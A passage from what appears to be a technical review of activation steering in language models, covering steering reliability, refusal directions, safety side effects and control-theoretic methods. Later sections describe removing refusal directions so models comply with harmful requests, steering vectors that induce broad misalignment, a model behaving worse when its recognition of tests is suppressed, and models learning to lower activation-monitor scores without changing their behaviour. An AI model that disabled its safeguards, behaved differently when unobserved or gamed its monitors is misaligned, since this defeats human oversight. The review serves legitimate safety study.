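The two models largely agreed on which datasets were easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so the difficulty seems to come mostly from the dataset. Some of the datasets may be poor. Tan and colleagues also suggest that the models may not represent the target linearly, or that what the researcher calls one behaviour may be several in the model. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

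### What predicts reliability

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked at the activations used to build steering vectors for an explanation of why the vectors are unreliable. They used 36 similar datasets with Llama 2 7B chat, built each vector from 250 pairs, and tested it on 500 other questions. About a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the intended behavior. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

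If dᵢ is the difference between the two activations in pair i and s is the average of these differences, then s is the steering vector. Braun and colleagues measured how well the pairs agree with it:

agreement = (1/n) Σ cos(dᵢ, s).

Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that covers this work at greater length, also reports the average length of the differences divided by the length of s. This ratio is always at least 1, and it grows as the differences cancel out. It was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable.

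If all the differences have the same length, the ratio equals 1 divided by the agreement. A ratio of 2 then means an average cosine of 0.5, or an angle of about 60°, and a ratio of 4 means 0.25, or about 76°. The lengths within each dataset varied fairly little, so these are reasonable estimates. So even on the most steerable datasets, the difference for a typical pair points well away from the steering vector.

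Braun and colleagues also measured how well the vector separates activations with the behaviour from those without it. They projected both groups onto the line through their averages and computed

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages on that line and σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, a cut-off halfway between them misplaces about 2% of activations when d′ is 4 and 31% when it is 1. A higher d′ also went with more reliable steering.

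Braun then tried directions found by logistic regression. The groups hardly overlapped along these directions, even on the least steerable datasets. This is only weak evidence that each behaviour has a good direction that the mean difference misses, because Braun checked the separation on the same 1,000 activations he used to fit each classifier. With 4,096 numbers per activation, logistic regression could probably have separated randomly labelled groups just as well.

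Agreement among the differences also predicts steering success better than it explains it. Braun and colleagues built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which varied in whether they included a filled-in answer, an instruction to show the behaviour, and five worked examples. The vectors for a given behaviour often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86 between prompt types, but no type steered clearly better than the others. With an instruction and no filled-in answer, the differences agreed so well that ten pairs were enough to produce a nearly stable vector on most datasets, yet steering was still unreliable. Depending on the prompt type, 29–43% of inputs were anti-steerable.

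A likely reason is that every pair contained the same instructions, so the differences agreed partly because they all reflected those instructions. Making the differences dᵢ more consistent also does not change a new input's gradient gᵢ, which the effect on that input depends on. More pairs would probably not have helped much either, because with the original prompts most vectors had almost stopped changing by 150 pairs.

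Checking agreement and d′ before steering takes very little computation, since the researcher already has the activations. The check can prevent reliance on a poor vector, but it doesn't show which inputs steering will fail on or provide a better vector. The evidence is also limited to one 2023 model and multiple-choice questions.

A later predictor, from *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers to see which tokens they already make likely. In tests on five models, the paper uses it to choose a layer and to predict whether steering will work at all. The paper divides concepts into those that a mean-difference vector can steer, those that need a non-linear method, and those that no method can steer. Showing that a concept belongs in the last group is hard, because an untried method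 might still work.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that the steerability of a sparse autoencoder feature depends on how closely other features' directions crowd its own, compared with what is usual for that autoencoder. How often features were active together explained little more. The evidence for this second finding is weak, because in one test 59 of the 75 features were never active on the 99 prompts used to measure joint activity, so they automatically scored zero.

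Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, found that the success of steering varied with the method, model, prompt, concept and strength. They used the changes that steering causes in the model's activations to predict success and two kinds of failure for particular prompts and strengths. These predictions are closer to what a user needs than a score for a whole dataset, but someone has to start steering the model before making them.

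### Concepts arranged in a circle

Some concepts have a known shape that isn't a line. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) mentions that researchers have found numbers in modular arithmetic on a helix (a circle combined with movement along a straight line).

When a concept is laid out on a circle, a vector that is right for one input can be wrong for another. If Monday is at (1,0) and the other days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, each day is about 51° after the one before. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is then about (−0.38,0.78). Adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90,0.43), gives (−1.28,1.22), which is about 18° back towards Wednesday. The vector that moves Monday one day later therefore moves Thursday slightly earlier. Averaging the one-day steps over all seven days gives zero, because together they lead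 back to the start.

Rotating the activation by 51° in the plane where the days lie on a circle moves each day to the next. This needs no separate vector for each day, but the researcher first has to find the plane and learn that the days form a circle in it. Rotation would also alter any other information stored in that plane, as Vu and Nguyen suspected happened in their smallest models.

A fixed vector can still be enough for a simpler goal, such as making the model answer "Wednesday" whatever day it started with. A researcher can remove the activation's component in the plane and then add Wednesday's position.

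### Steering along a curve

Raval and colleagues propose a method for concepts whose shape the researcher doesn't know. They begin with evidence that activation spaces are curved. On a curved surface, the shortest path that stays on the surface is longer than a straight line through space. If two points are a quarter of a circle apart, for example, the path along the circle is about 1.11 times as long as the straight line between them.

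Raval and colleagues estimated such paths for activations by training variational autoencoders, networks that compress each activation into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. They measured the shortest path between two activations along the surface formed by the reconstructions and divided its length by the straight-line distance between the compressed versions. Across four concepts, many of these ratios were far from 1, and the typical ratio differed between concepts.

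This is weaker evidence of curvature than it appears. The ratio, as defined, compares a distance in activation space with one in the compressed space. A network that tripled every distance when reconstructing the activations would give a ratio of 3 even if the activations lay on a flat surface. The method also counts paths as longer where the networks disagree, so some of the distortion may come from gaps in the training data.

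Their steering method, which they call Curveball steering, doesn't depend on that measurement. It gives each activation new coordinates in which a curve may become a straight line, takes a step in those coordinates, and converts the result back. To find the coordinates, it uses PCA with a polynomial kernel,

k(x,y) = (x·y + γ)ᵖ,

where p is 2 or 3. For activations with two numbers, p = 2 and γ = 0, this equals the ordinary dot product of the expanded vectors (x₁², √2x₁x₂, x₂²) and (y₁², √2y₁y₂, y₂²). In the example at the start of this section, both present inputs become (1,√2,1) and both absent inputs become (1,−√2,1). The mean difference is now (0,2√2,0), so a concept with no mean-difference vector in the original coordinates has a clear one in the new coordinates.

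If φ(h) stands for the new coordinates of activation h, φ⁻¹ for the conversion back, and z for the direction between the class averages in the new coordinates, the steered activation is

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αz) + [h − φ⁻¹(φ(h))].

The part in square brackets is whatever the conversion fails to reproduce, and adding it back keeps that information. The conversion can only be approximate. In the example, (1,1) and (−1,−1) have the same new coordinates, so those coordinates don't determine which of the two points the method should return.

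On artificial data, the method and ordinary steering performed similarly when the surface was nearly flat. On strongly curved surfaces, ordinary steering pushed points about three times as far off the surface. The results for language models were mixed. The first four rows of this table show the increase in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points, and the others show the increase in a language model's rating of the trait, from 0 to 100:

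| Target | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
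| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Raval and colleagues' method did better than linear steering in 10 of the 16 comparisons, worse in five and the same in one, although they say that it consistently outperforms linear steering. It did best on the multiple-choice questions. On open-ended answers from Llama, linear steering did much better for humour and rudeness.

The largest gain, for corrigibility in Phi, also needs caution, because the linear settings may have been poorly suited to the multiple-choice tests. Linear steering changed almost none of Phi's multiple-choice answers, yet it raised all four trait ratings by at least 61 points.

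Raval and colleagues offer better evidence for the method's flexibility. When they divided the activations for corrigibility into clusters and computed a vector for each, many of these vectors pointed well away from the overall one. Curveball steering also changes the direction and size of its push from one activation to another. For power-seeking, self-awareness and wealth-seeking, it tended to push activations further when they had further to go, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.54. The correlation was −0.42 for corrigibility, the only multiple-choice behaviour on which linear steering did better in Llama. They suggest checking this correlation before choosing a method. This check seems worth trying, but eight concepts are too few to establish how well it works.

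Because of this flexibility, steering takes more data and computation. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 examples per concept, whereas a mean-difference vector usually takes a few hundred pairs. The method must also convert every steered activation into the new coordinates and back, which kernel PCA ordinarily does by comparing the activation with every training example. Raval and colleagues tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters.

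### Training an edit that depends on context

Zou and colleagues' contrast vectors compute a separate change for each input, but they triple the computation for every answer. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) instead train one set of low-rank adapters for many concepts. The adapters modify the query, key, value and output matrices of every attention layer.

Although the adapters stay fixed after training, their effect varies with the text. Let Δqᵢ and Δkⱼ be the changes they cause in the query at position i and the key at position j. The attention score between the two positions changes by

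[qᵢ·Δkⱼ + Δqᵢ·kⱼ + Δqᵢ·Δkⱼ]/√d.

With an ordinary steering vector, only the middle term can move attention from one token to another. With MetaSteer, all three terms can, because the change to each key, Δkⱼ, depends on the token at position j. MetaSteer can also change what the heads copy.

Jafari and colleagues trained the adapters on preferred and rejected answers for a large pool of concepts. If ρ(y) is the logarithm of the ratio between the adapted model's probability of answer y and the original model's, training reduces

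−log σ(βρ(y₊) − βρ(y₋)),

where y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ the rejected one, β a positive constant and σ the same function as in RePS. The loss falls as the adapted model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. The model receives both the instruction and the concept, so the same adapters can serve concepts that weren't in the training data.

On AxBench, which scores from 0 to 2, they compared MetaSteer with prompting, the strongest reference method there:

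| Model | Overall score, prompting | Overall score, MetaSteer | Following instructions, prompting | Following instructions, MetaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.32 | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.05 | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.24 | 1.52 | 1.80 | 1.58 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 1.35 | 1.57 | 1.85 | 1.72 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.53 | 1.59 | 1.89 | 1.74 |

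MetaSteer scored higher overall on every model, mostly because its answers contained more of the requested concept. It followed instructions less well on five of the six models. The test also suits MetaSteer because its training concepts come from the same source as AxBench's.

Two other benchmarks are further from the training data. On one, which tests whether a model answers in a chosen language, MetaSteer beat the best reference method on all six models, by 0.7 to 9.9 points out of 100. On the other, a test of personality traits, it was ahead on three models and behind on three, always by a small margin.

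These results support preference-trained adapters as a way to steer towards new concepts. They don't show how much of the improvement comes from context dependence, because MetaSteer also has far more trainable parameters than a steering vector and learns from a large pool of examples. It needs separate training for each model. It also doesn't produce a single direction that a researcher could read, remove or compare with others, so it lacks most of what makes steering vectors attractive to someone who wants to understand a concept as well as control it.

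### How many directions control refusal

Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that one direction largely controls refusal. Adding it made a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. Later researchers found other directions that also control refusal.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every vector

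c = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with each λᵢ at least 0,

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another. The condition on the λ's excludes vectors such as −b₁, which would weaken refusal instead of strengthening it. Wollschläger and colleagues trained cones of increasing dimension. To test each cone, they sampled 256 directions from it, removed each in turn from the model's activations, and measured how often the model then complied with harmful requests. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

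A cone shows that many directions can control refusal, but not that refusal needs many directions. Suppose a model refuses whenever x₁ + x₂ is above 3, and that a harmful request has the activation (2,2). Removing the component along (1,0) leaves (0,2), whose sum is 2, so the model complies. Removing the component along (0,1) has the same result. Adding 4 along either direction to a harmless request at (0,0) makes the model refuse. Every direction between these two also has both effects, even though the decision depends on a single number, x₁ + x₂.

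Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors may work this way, since they pointed in quite different directions but acted through largely the same circuit. Wollschläger and colleagues also found several refusal directions that they describe as independent. These directions are better evidence of a richer structure than the cones are.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, studied how many directions are needed. They call a behaviour t-dimensionally steerable if adding or removing more directions improves control up to t directions and makes little difference after that. To remove several directions at once, they use

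h′ = (I − P)h,

where Ph is the part of the activation that lies in the subspace spanned by those directions. They count a response as a success only if it is coherent as well as showing the intended change.

One study compared refusal that comes from safety training with refusal in general, such as declining to explain nuclear fusion because the prompt says to refuse everything. For safety refusal, it used the differences between activations on harmful and harmless requests. For general refusal, it used the differences between activations after the model answered a harmless question and after the model refused the same question. The study then extracted one, two, three or five directions from each set of differences, using PCA and two similar methods, and tested them on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B.

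One direction was enough to control safety refusal in both models. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones, even when the prompt told them to decline. Using more directions had little further effect. Several methods found different directions that worked about equally well, which is consistent with a cone of refusal directions.

The safety directions did little, however, to stop a model from refusing when the prompt included an instruction to refuse everything. Five directions taken from general refusals didn't give reliable control either. In Llama, removing them was ineffective on all four sets of test prompts, although adding them could produce refusals. In Qwen, removing them changed the refusals but also made many responses incoherent. Each additional direction removed may therefore take away information that the model uses for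 something else.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a much more complex geometry than safety refusal. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the safety directions came from activations just before the model would answer and the general directions came from activations after it had finished. Ye and colleagues found that activations from just before an answer usually produce much better steering vectors, so some of the failure may come from reading the general activations after the answer. The result also covers only the five-dimensional subspaces that these methods found, and another subspace might work better.

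The evidence that safety directions don't cover all refusals is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the general directions. The same directions that removed safety refusals did not remove refusals required by the prompt. A low score on a safety-refusal direction is therefore not good evidence that a monitored model will comply.

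## When steering changes more than intended

A steering vector can have unintended effects even when it points in the right direction for every input. If the strength is too high, the text becomes incoherent. At a moderate strength, the vector can change a second concept as well as the intended one, and later layers can alter the change before it reaches the output.

### Too much of the right direction

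In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) work out the effect of steering strength in a simplified language model, then check their predictions on eleven real ones. The simplified model stores one vector for each context, has a single output matrix, and has learned its training data perfectly. They steer it with a mean-difference vector v.

For each token z, let M(z) be the average of log p(z) over contexts that contain the concept, minus the average over contexts that don't. Steering with strength α changes the token's probability to

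p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(y) exp(αM(y)),

where the sum covers all tokens y. As α grows, log p_α(z) changes at a rate of M(z) minus the current average of M. That average keeps rising, because steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M. A typical token therefore becomes more likely until the average overtakes its own M, and then becomes less likely. Only the tokens with the highest M keep rising throughout.

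In an invented example, we steer towards joy. "Ecstatic" has M = 2, "pleasant" has M = 1, and all other tokens have M = 0:

| Strength | "Ecstatic" | "Pleasant" | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% |
| 4 | 83.7% | 13.8% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 97.8% | 2.2% | under 0.1% |

The combined probability of the two joyful words rises with steering strength along an S-shaped curve, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict for a concept as a whole. A score that measures only joy would therefore be highest at the greatest strength, where the model writes "ecstatic" almost every time.

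They also derived the cost to the model's general ability to predict text. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p for the tokens that actually come next, so lower is better. For small α, it increases by about

½α² × (the average variance of M).

Doubling a small strength α roughly doubles its effect on the concept but quadruples the increase in cross-entropy, so weak steering does comparatively little damage. The formula has no term proportional to α because the unsteered model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy. Steering can still improve performance on a particular task, because real models are not perfectly trained and the result concerns average performance on all text.

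In a real transformer, the rescaling step limits the damage. When αv is much longer than the rest of the activation, rescaling leaves little except the direction of v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if such a long vector is added at every position, the output stops depending on the prompt. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose as steering strength moved away from zero in either direction and levelled off at extreme strengths, as predicted. The share of answers showing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, except in some cases where the output became mostly punctuation.

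They suggest choosing the steering strength much as Torop and colleagues do, but with a limit on cross-entropy instead of GPT-4o's evaluation of the text. In the simplified model, the strength at which a token peaks depends on the context, so no single strength is best for every prompt. Strengths from different experiments are comparable only if the vectors have the same length.

### A second concept moves too

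Let v be the steering vector and w the direction of another concept, both of length 1. After steering, the reading of the other concept is

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v).

The side effect is therefore α times the dot product of the two directions, which here is their cosine. If the cosine is 0.2, steering with a strength of 10 raises the other concept's reading by 2.

Whether a changed reading matters depends on how the model uses it. Suppose the model refuses requests whose reading along a refusal direction is above 5, and a harmful request has a reading of 6. We steer towards friendliness with a vector whose cosine with the refusal direction is −0.2. At a strength of 4, the reading falls to 5.2 and the model still refuses. At a strength of 10, it falls to 4 and the model complies. A safety test at the lower strength would have missed the problem.

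Subtracting (w·v)w from v removes the overlap between v and w. If their cosine is 0.2, the corrected vector still moves the activation 96% as far along v. The correction only protects concepts that someone has measured, and it assumes that w is the direction that later layers use.

### Measured effects on refusal

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of overlap on six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used contrastive activation addition to build steering vectors for behaviours with no obvious connection to refusal, such as openness to experience and claims of self-awareness. They measured how often the steered models gave unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreak templates.

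Steering typically changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points without a jailbreak, but with one it raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on which behaviour was steered. Steering towards sycophancy generally made the models less safe, as one might expect. But steering towards coordinating with other AIs made them safer, which is harder to explain from the meaning of the behaviour.

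The cosine between each steering vector and the model's refusal direction predicted these changes well, except in the smallest model. The table uses Li and colleagues' fitted lines for one of the jailbreaks. The middle column shows how many more points attack success rises, per unit of steering strength, when the cosine is 0.2 lower. The last column shows how much the average safety effect shrank, with and without jailbreaks, when they removed the refusal component from the steering vectors:

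| Model | Correlation with cosine | Extra rise for a cosine 0.2 lower | Reduction after removing overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.15 | −0.3 points | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.93 | 7.3 points | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | −0.93 | 16.4 points | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.92 | 25.0 points | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.95 | 36.1 points | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.94 | 38.7 points | 19% |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. That may be right, but the side effect also depends on the length of the steering vector, which the cosine does not measure. Longer vectors in the larger models could produce part of the same pattern.

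The last column is more important because it shows that removing the overlap reduced the safety effect but left at least 75% of it. The overlap therefore causes some of the effect, and the cosine is a useful warning sign, but removing the refusal component fixes little of the problem. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may involve several directions, so removing one leaves the others, or that later layers may recreate the refusal component from what is left of the vector.

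Overlap with a refusal direction can't explain every case. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which even random vectors weakened refusal. A random vector barely overlaps with any one direction, so these probably worked by disturbing the model more generally. The paper also cites Xiong and colleagues, who found that steering a model towards valid JSON, a structured data format, made jailbreaks more successful.

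Steering can also unintentionally change how often models refuse harmless requests. In the Qwen models, adding the self-awareness vector made these refusals less frequent, while adding a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points partly along the refusal direction, made them much more frequent. The second vector would look like a safety improvement to anyone who tested only harmful requests.

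### Steering vectors that cause broad misalignment

Rank-1 adapters can make a model misbehave well beyond the subject of their training data, and Cao and colleagues found that steering vectors can have a similar effect. They fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code. They ran each original model and its fine-tuned version on the same 6,000 programming prompts and took the average difference between their activations. They then added a multiple of this difference to the original model's activations at selected layers while it processed the prompt and generated the first few tokens of its answer.

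The table shows how often four of the six models gave a coherent, harmful answer on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice also caused harmful answers. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code did not cause a comparable increase in harmful answers, which is good evidence that the effect depends on what the model learned and not just on disturbing its activations.

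Cao and colleagues conclude that steering is generally more dangerous than the fine-tuning it came from. The comparison is uneven, because they added three times the average difference that fine-tuning had produced. On the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of harmful answers was 0.3% at a strength of 1, 37.4% at 2.5 and zero at 5. At a strength of 5, only 4 of the 313 answers were coherent enough to count, so the zero doesn't mean that the model had become safe again.

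It is also unclear how much of this is misalignment in the original sense. Emergent misalignment was first seen on ordinary questions, in models that could still refuse directly harmful requests. StrongREJECT and the other benchmark in this study consist of harmful requests, so a vector that only weakened refusal would score highly on them, and Li and colleagues have shown how easily that can happen. Cao and colleagues cite better-suited evidence for the broader claim from Dunefsky and Cohan, whose vectors for writing vulnerable code also produced harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions. But Korznikov and colleagues found that the effects of their vectors spread little from one subject to another. The safest conclusion is that some narrowly trained vectors cause broad harm and that how the vector is built makes a large difference.

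### What later layers do to the edit

The dot product w·v describes the side effect at the layer where steering happens. Later layers can change it. For a small edit δ, each layer acts approximately as a matrix:

δ(k+1) = A(k) δ(k).

A(k) is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output number changes with each input number. Because a layer adds its output to the residual stream, the edit passes through unchanged unless it changes what the heads or the MLP output. If those changes shrink the edit by 10% at every layer, 12% of it is left after 20 layers, and if they enlarge it by 10% at every layer, it becomes 6.7 times as large.

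The layers can also turn the edit. After n layers, the side effect on the second concept is

α w·(A(n)⋯A(1)v),

where w is now that concept's direction at the later layer. This can be large even when the two directions were perpendicular at the start, as Li and colleagues' second explanation requires. McGrath and colleagues' ablation experiments showed the opposite problem for anyone who wants to control a model, because later layers made up for much of what the researchers had removed.

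Steering at several layers allows corrections along the way. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat the layers as steps in time and use a method from control engineering. At layer k, the error e(k) is the average activation on examples with the desired behaviour minus the average on the examples being steered. If u(k) is the correction added there, the error at the next layer is approximately

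e(k+1) = A(k)(e(k) − u(k)) + d(k),

where d(k) collects disturbances such as differences between prompts.

Ordinary mean-difference steering applies a correction proportional to the current error, u(k) = K_p e(k). Suppose the error is a single number that starts at 4, A is 1, K_p is 0.5, and every layer adds a disturbance of 1. The error goes 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and settles at 2. At 2, the correction removes 1 and the disturbance adds 1, so the error never disappears. Setting K_p to 1 reduces the final error to 1, but setting it to 2 makes the error alternate between 4 and −3 without settling.

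A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adds two terms:

u(k) = K_p e(k) + K_i [e(0) + … + e(k−1)] + K_d [e(k) − e(k−1)].

The integral term, with gain K_i, grows while the error is positive, so it can eventually cancel a constant disturbance. In the example, with K_p back at 0.5 and K_i = 0.1, the error falls from 4 to 3, 2.1, 1.35, 0.77, 0.34 and 0.05, then overshoots to about −0.26 before returning towards zero. The derivative term, with gain K_d, reduces the overshoot by weakening the correction when the error is falling quickly.

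Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under stability conditions, the integral term cancels only the part of the disturbance that a layer can produce in response to a change in its input. The correction enters before the layer, so it can't cancel the rest. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the error levelled off above zero with proportional steering and came close to zero with PID steering.

PID steering had only a small practical advantage over proportional steering computed layer by layer. A classifier judged 0.68% of Gemma 2 2B's continuations toxic with proportional steering and 0.51% with PID steering. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 1.21% and 0.72%. The results varied by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points between runs, so these differences are not very reliable.

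### Feedback from the current prompt

PID steering also calculates its corrections beforehand, from averages over training prompts. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) object in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* that this is effectively control without feedback, because a new prompt gets the same corrections whatever its own error is.

Their method measures the activation at the last token of each prompt, layer by layer, and adds

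u(k) = (β(k) − v(k)·h(k)) K(k)v(k).

The unit vector v(k) is the concept's direction at layer k, and β(k) is the desired reading. If the target is 4 and the current reading is 1, the method applies a correction of size 3, and if the reading is already 4, it applies none. If K(k) were the identity matrix, this would be the same as projecting out the direction and adding back a fixed amount of it.

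Skifstad and colleagues choose the matrices K(k) with the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard technique that minimises a weighted sum, over all the layers, of the squared distance from the target and the squared size of the edits. The calculation uses the layers' Jacobians, so it can make an edit smaller to begin with if a later layer will enlarge it.

Computing new Jacobians for every prompt would be slow, so the method computes the matrices once and reuses them. This works only if a layer behaves similarly on different prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the similarity of the Jacobians' main directions, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but only about 0.5 in middle layers, even for prompts on the same subject. The approximation is therefore least accurate in the middle layers, where steering vectors usually work best.

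It still worked well on toxicity. The table shows Skifstad and colleagues' results on 1,000 prompts. Mean-AcT is a mean-difference method and so a form of proportional control:

| Model | Toxic, no steering | Mean-AcT | PID | Linear-quadratic | Perplexity, no steering → linear-quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16% | 0.50% | 0.86% | 0.18% | 8.95 → 12.26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14% | 0.72% | 0.70% | 0.12% | 6.74 → 8.35 |
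| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.26% | 3.64% | 3.52% | 0.12% | 8.30 → 9.01 |

PID steering had no consistent advantage over Mean-AcT in these tests, but rival researchers ran them. The linear-quadratic method removed the most toxicity on all three models. It also raised perplexity by 37% on Gemma, which is not the minimal effect that Skifstad and colleagues describe, although their description is fair for Qwen.

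Better control of one concept doesn't prevent changes to others. Steering Qwen 2.5 14B towards truthful answers raised its combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 53.2 to 76.3, but lowered its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU from 78.8% to 71.7%. Qwen 2.5 32B gained even more on truthfulness and lost about seven points on MMLU. The controller takes readings only along the chosen direction, so it can't correct changes in anything else.

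### Activations that no prompt produces

Safety researchers sometimes steer a model into harmful behaviour and treat the result as a sign of what users could get it to do. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, steering puts the model into a state that no prompt produces.

Their starting point is that a model can receive only a countable number of prompts, and a finite number if its context window is limited. The activations that prompts produce are therefore separate points in a continuous space, and a shifted activation would have to land exactly on one of them. The proof goes as follows:

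1. Take the steered activation on one prompt and the ordinary activation on another, and write the squared distance between them as a function of the model's weights.
2. If the MLPs use a smooth function such as GELU, this distance is a real-analytic function, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point.
3. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has probability zero.
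4. Find one set of weights for which the distance isn't zero. This rules out the first possibility.

Since the number of prompt pairs is countable, the chance that any pair matches is also zero.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic and weights initialized at random from a continuous distribution. It relies on earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues for the claim that a finite amount of gradient training preserves the result. For mean-difference vectors, it requires at least two prompts on each side, because with only one, adding the difference at strength 1 to the negative prompt's activation would give exactly the positive prompt's activation. Mishra and colleagues also consider a vector chosen to force a match at one token, and prove that the activations almost surely differ at the next.

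The theorem covers only exact matches. Adding a random vector one billionth as long as the activation would also produce a state that no prompt matches exactly, but no user would notice the difference. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches for future work, and their theory doesn't cover models that store numbers at low precision. The proof therefore leaves open whether prompts can produce the same behaviour as steering. It does undermine the inference that if a steered model does something, some prompt must put the model into the same state.

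Their experiments provide some evidence on near matches. In three models with at most about a billion parameters, they tried to recover prompts from activations by testing every token at each position in turn. The search recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time, and even the closest match was far from the steered activation. The closest tokens usually formed the original prompt, which produced the model's unsteered answer.

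This search considered only prompts of the original length. A separate test added up to 64 examples of harmful answers before the request. With enough examples, the model complied more often, but its activations moved further from those produced by steering. Prompting and steering can evidently produce similar behaviour through different activations.

In a comparison of two versions of Llama 3 8B, a simple text-based attack succeeded on 93% of harmful requests to the standard version, and steering succeeded on 99%. On a version trained to withstand disturbances to its activations, the text attack never succeeded, but steering still succeeded on 91%. Steering is a realistic threat for models with public weights. If users can reach a model only through text, a successful steering attack is a reason to look for a prompt that has the same effect, but weak evidence that one exists.

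The same caution applies when developers use steering in their own safety tests. Mishra and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe answers under standard conditions. Steering that suppressed the model's recognition of tests increased unsafe behaviour, and one vector produced misaligned behaviour in 8% of cases. The model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, or the vector may have directly weakened the effects of its safety training. Random vectors of the same length would be a useful comparison.

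Developers can also train models to detect steering, and a steered test of such a model may no longer resemble ordinary use. Training a model against a monitor that reads its activations can make the monitor unreliable, because the model may learn to lower the monitor's score without changing the monitored behaviour.

| Cause | Visible sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Strength too high | Repeated words, stray punctuation, answers that ignore the prompt | Try a range of strengths and score coherence as well as the target behaviour |
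| Overlap with another concept | More successful jailbreaks, or more refusals of harmless requests | Measure cosines with known safety directions, then run both kinds of request with and without steering |
| Later layers shrink, enlarge or turn the edit | Weak or excessive effect, or a change in an unrelated behaviour | Read both concepts at every layer after the edit |
| Proportional correction against a constant disturbance | The reading levels off short of its target | Plot the remaining error by layer on new prompts |
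| Vector built from harmful narrow training | Harmful answers on unrelated subjects | Ask harmful and ordinary questions at several strengths, and compare with a vector from harmless training |
| Steered state that no prompt matches | Behaviour appears under steering but not under prompting | Test prompt attacks separately and report both results |
| Model has learned to notice steering | It comments on the interference or changes its behaviour in response | Compare with random vectors of the same length |
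| Training against the monitor | Monitor scores improve but behaviour doesn't | Check behaviour directly and use a monitor that played no part in training |

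## Which approach does better on which task

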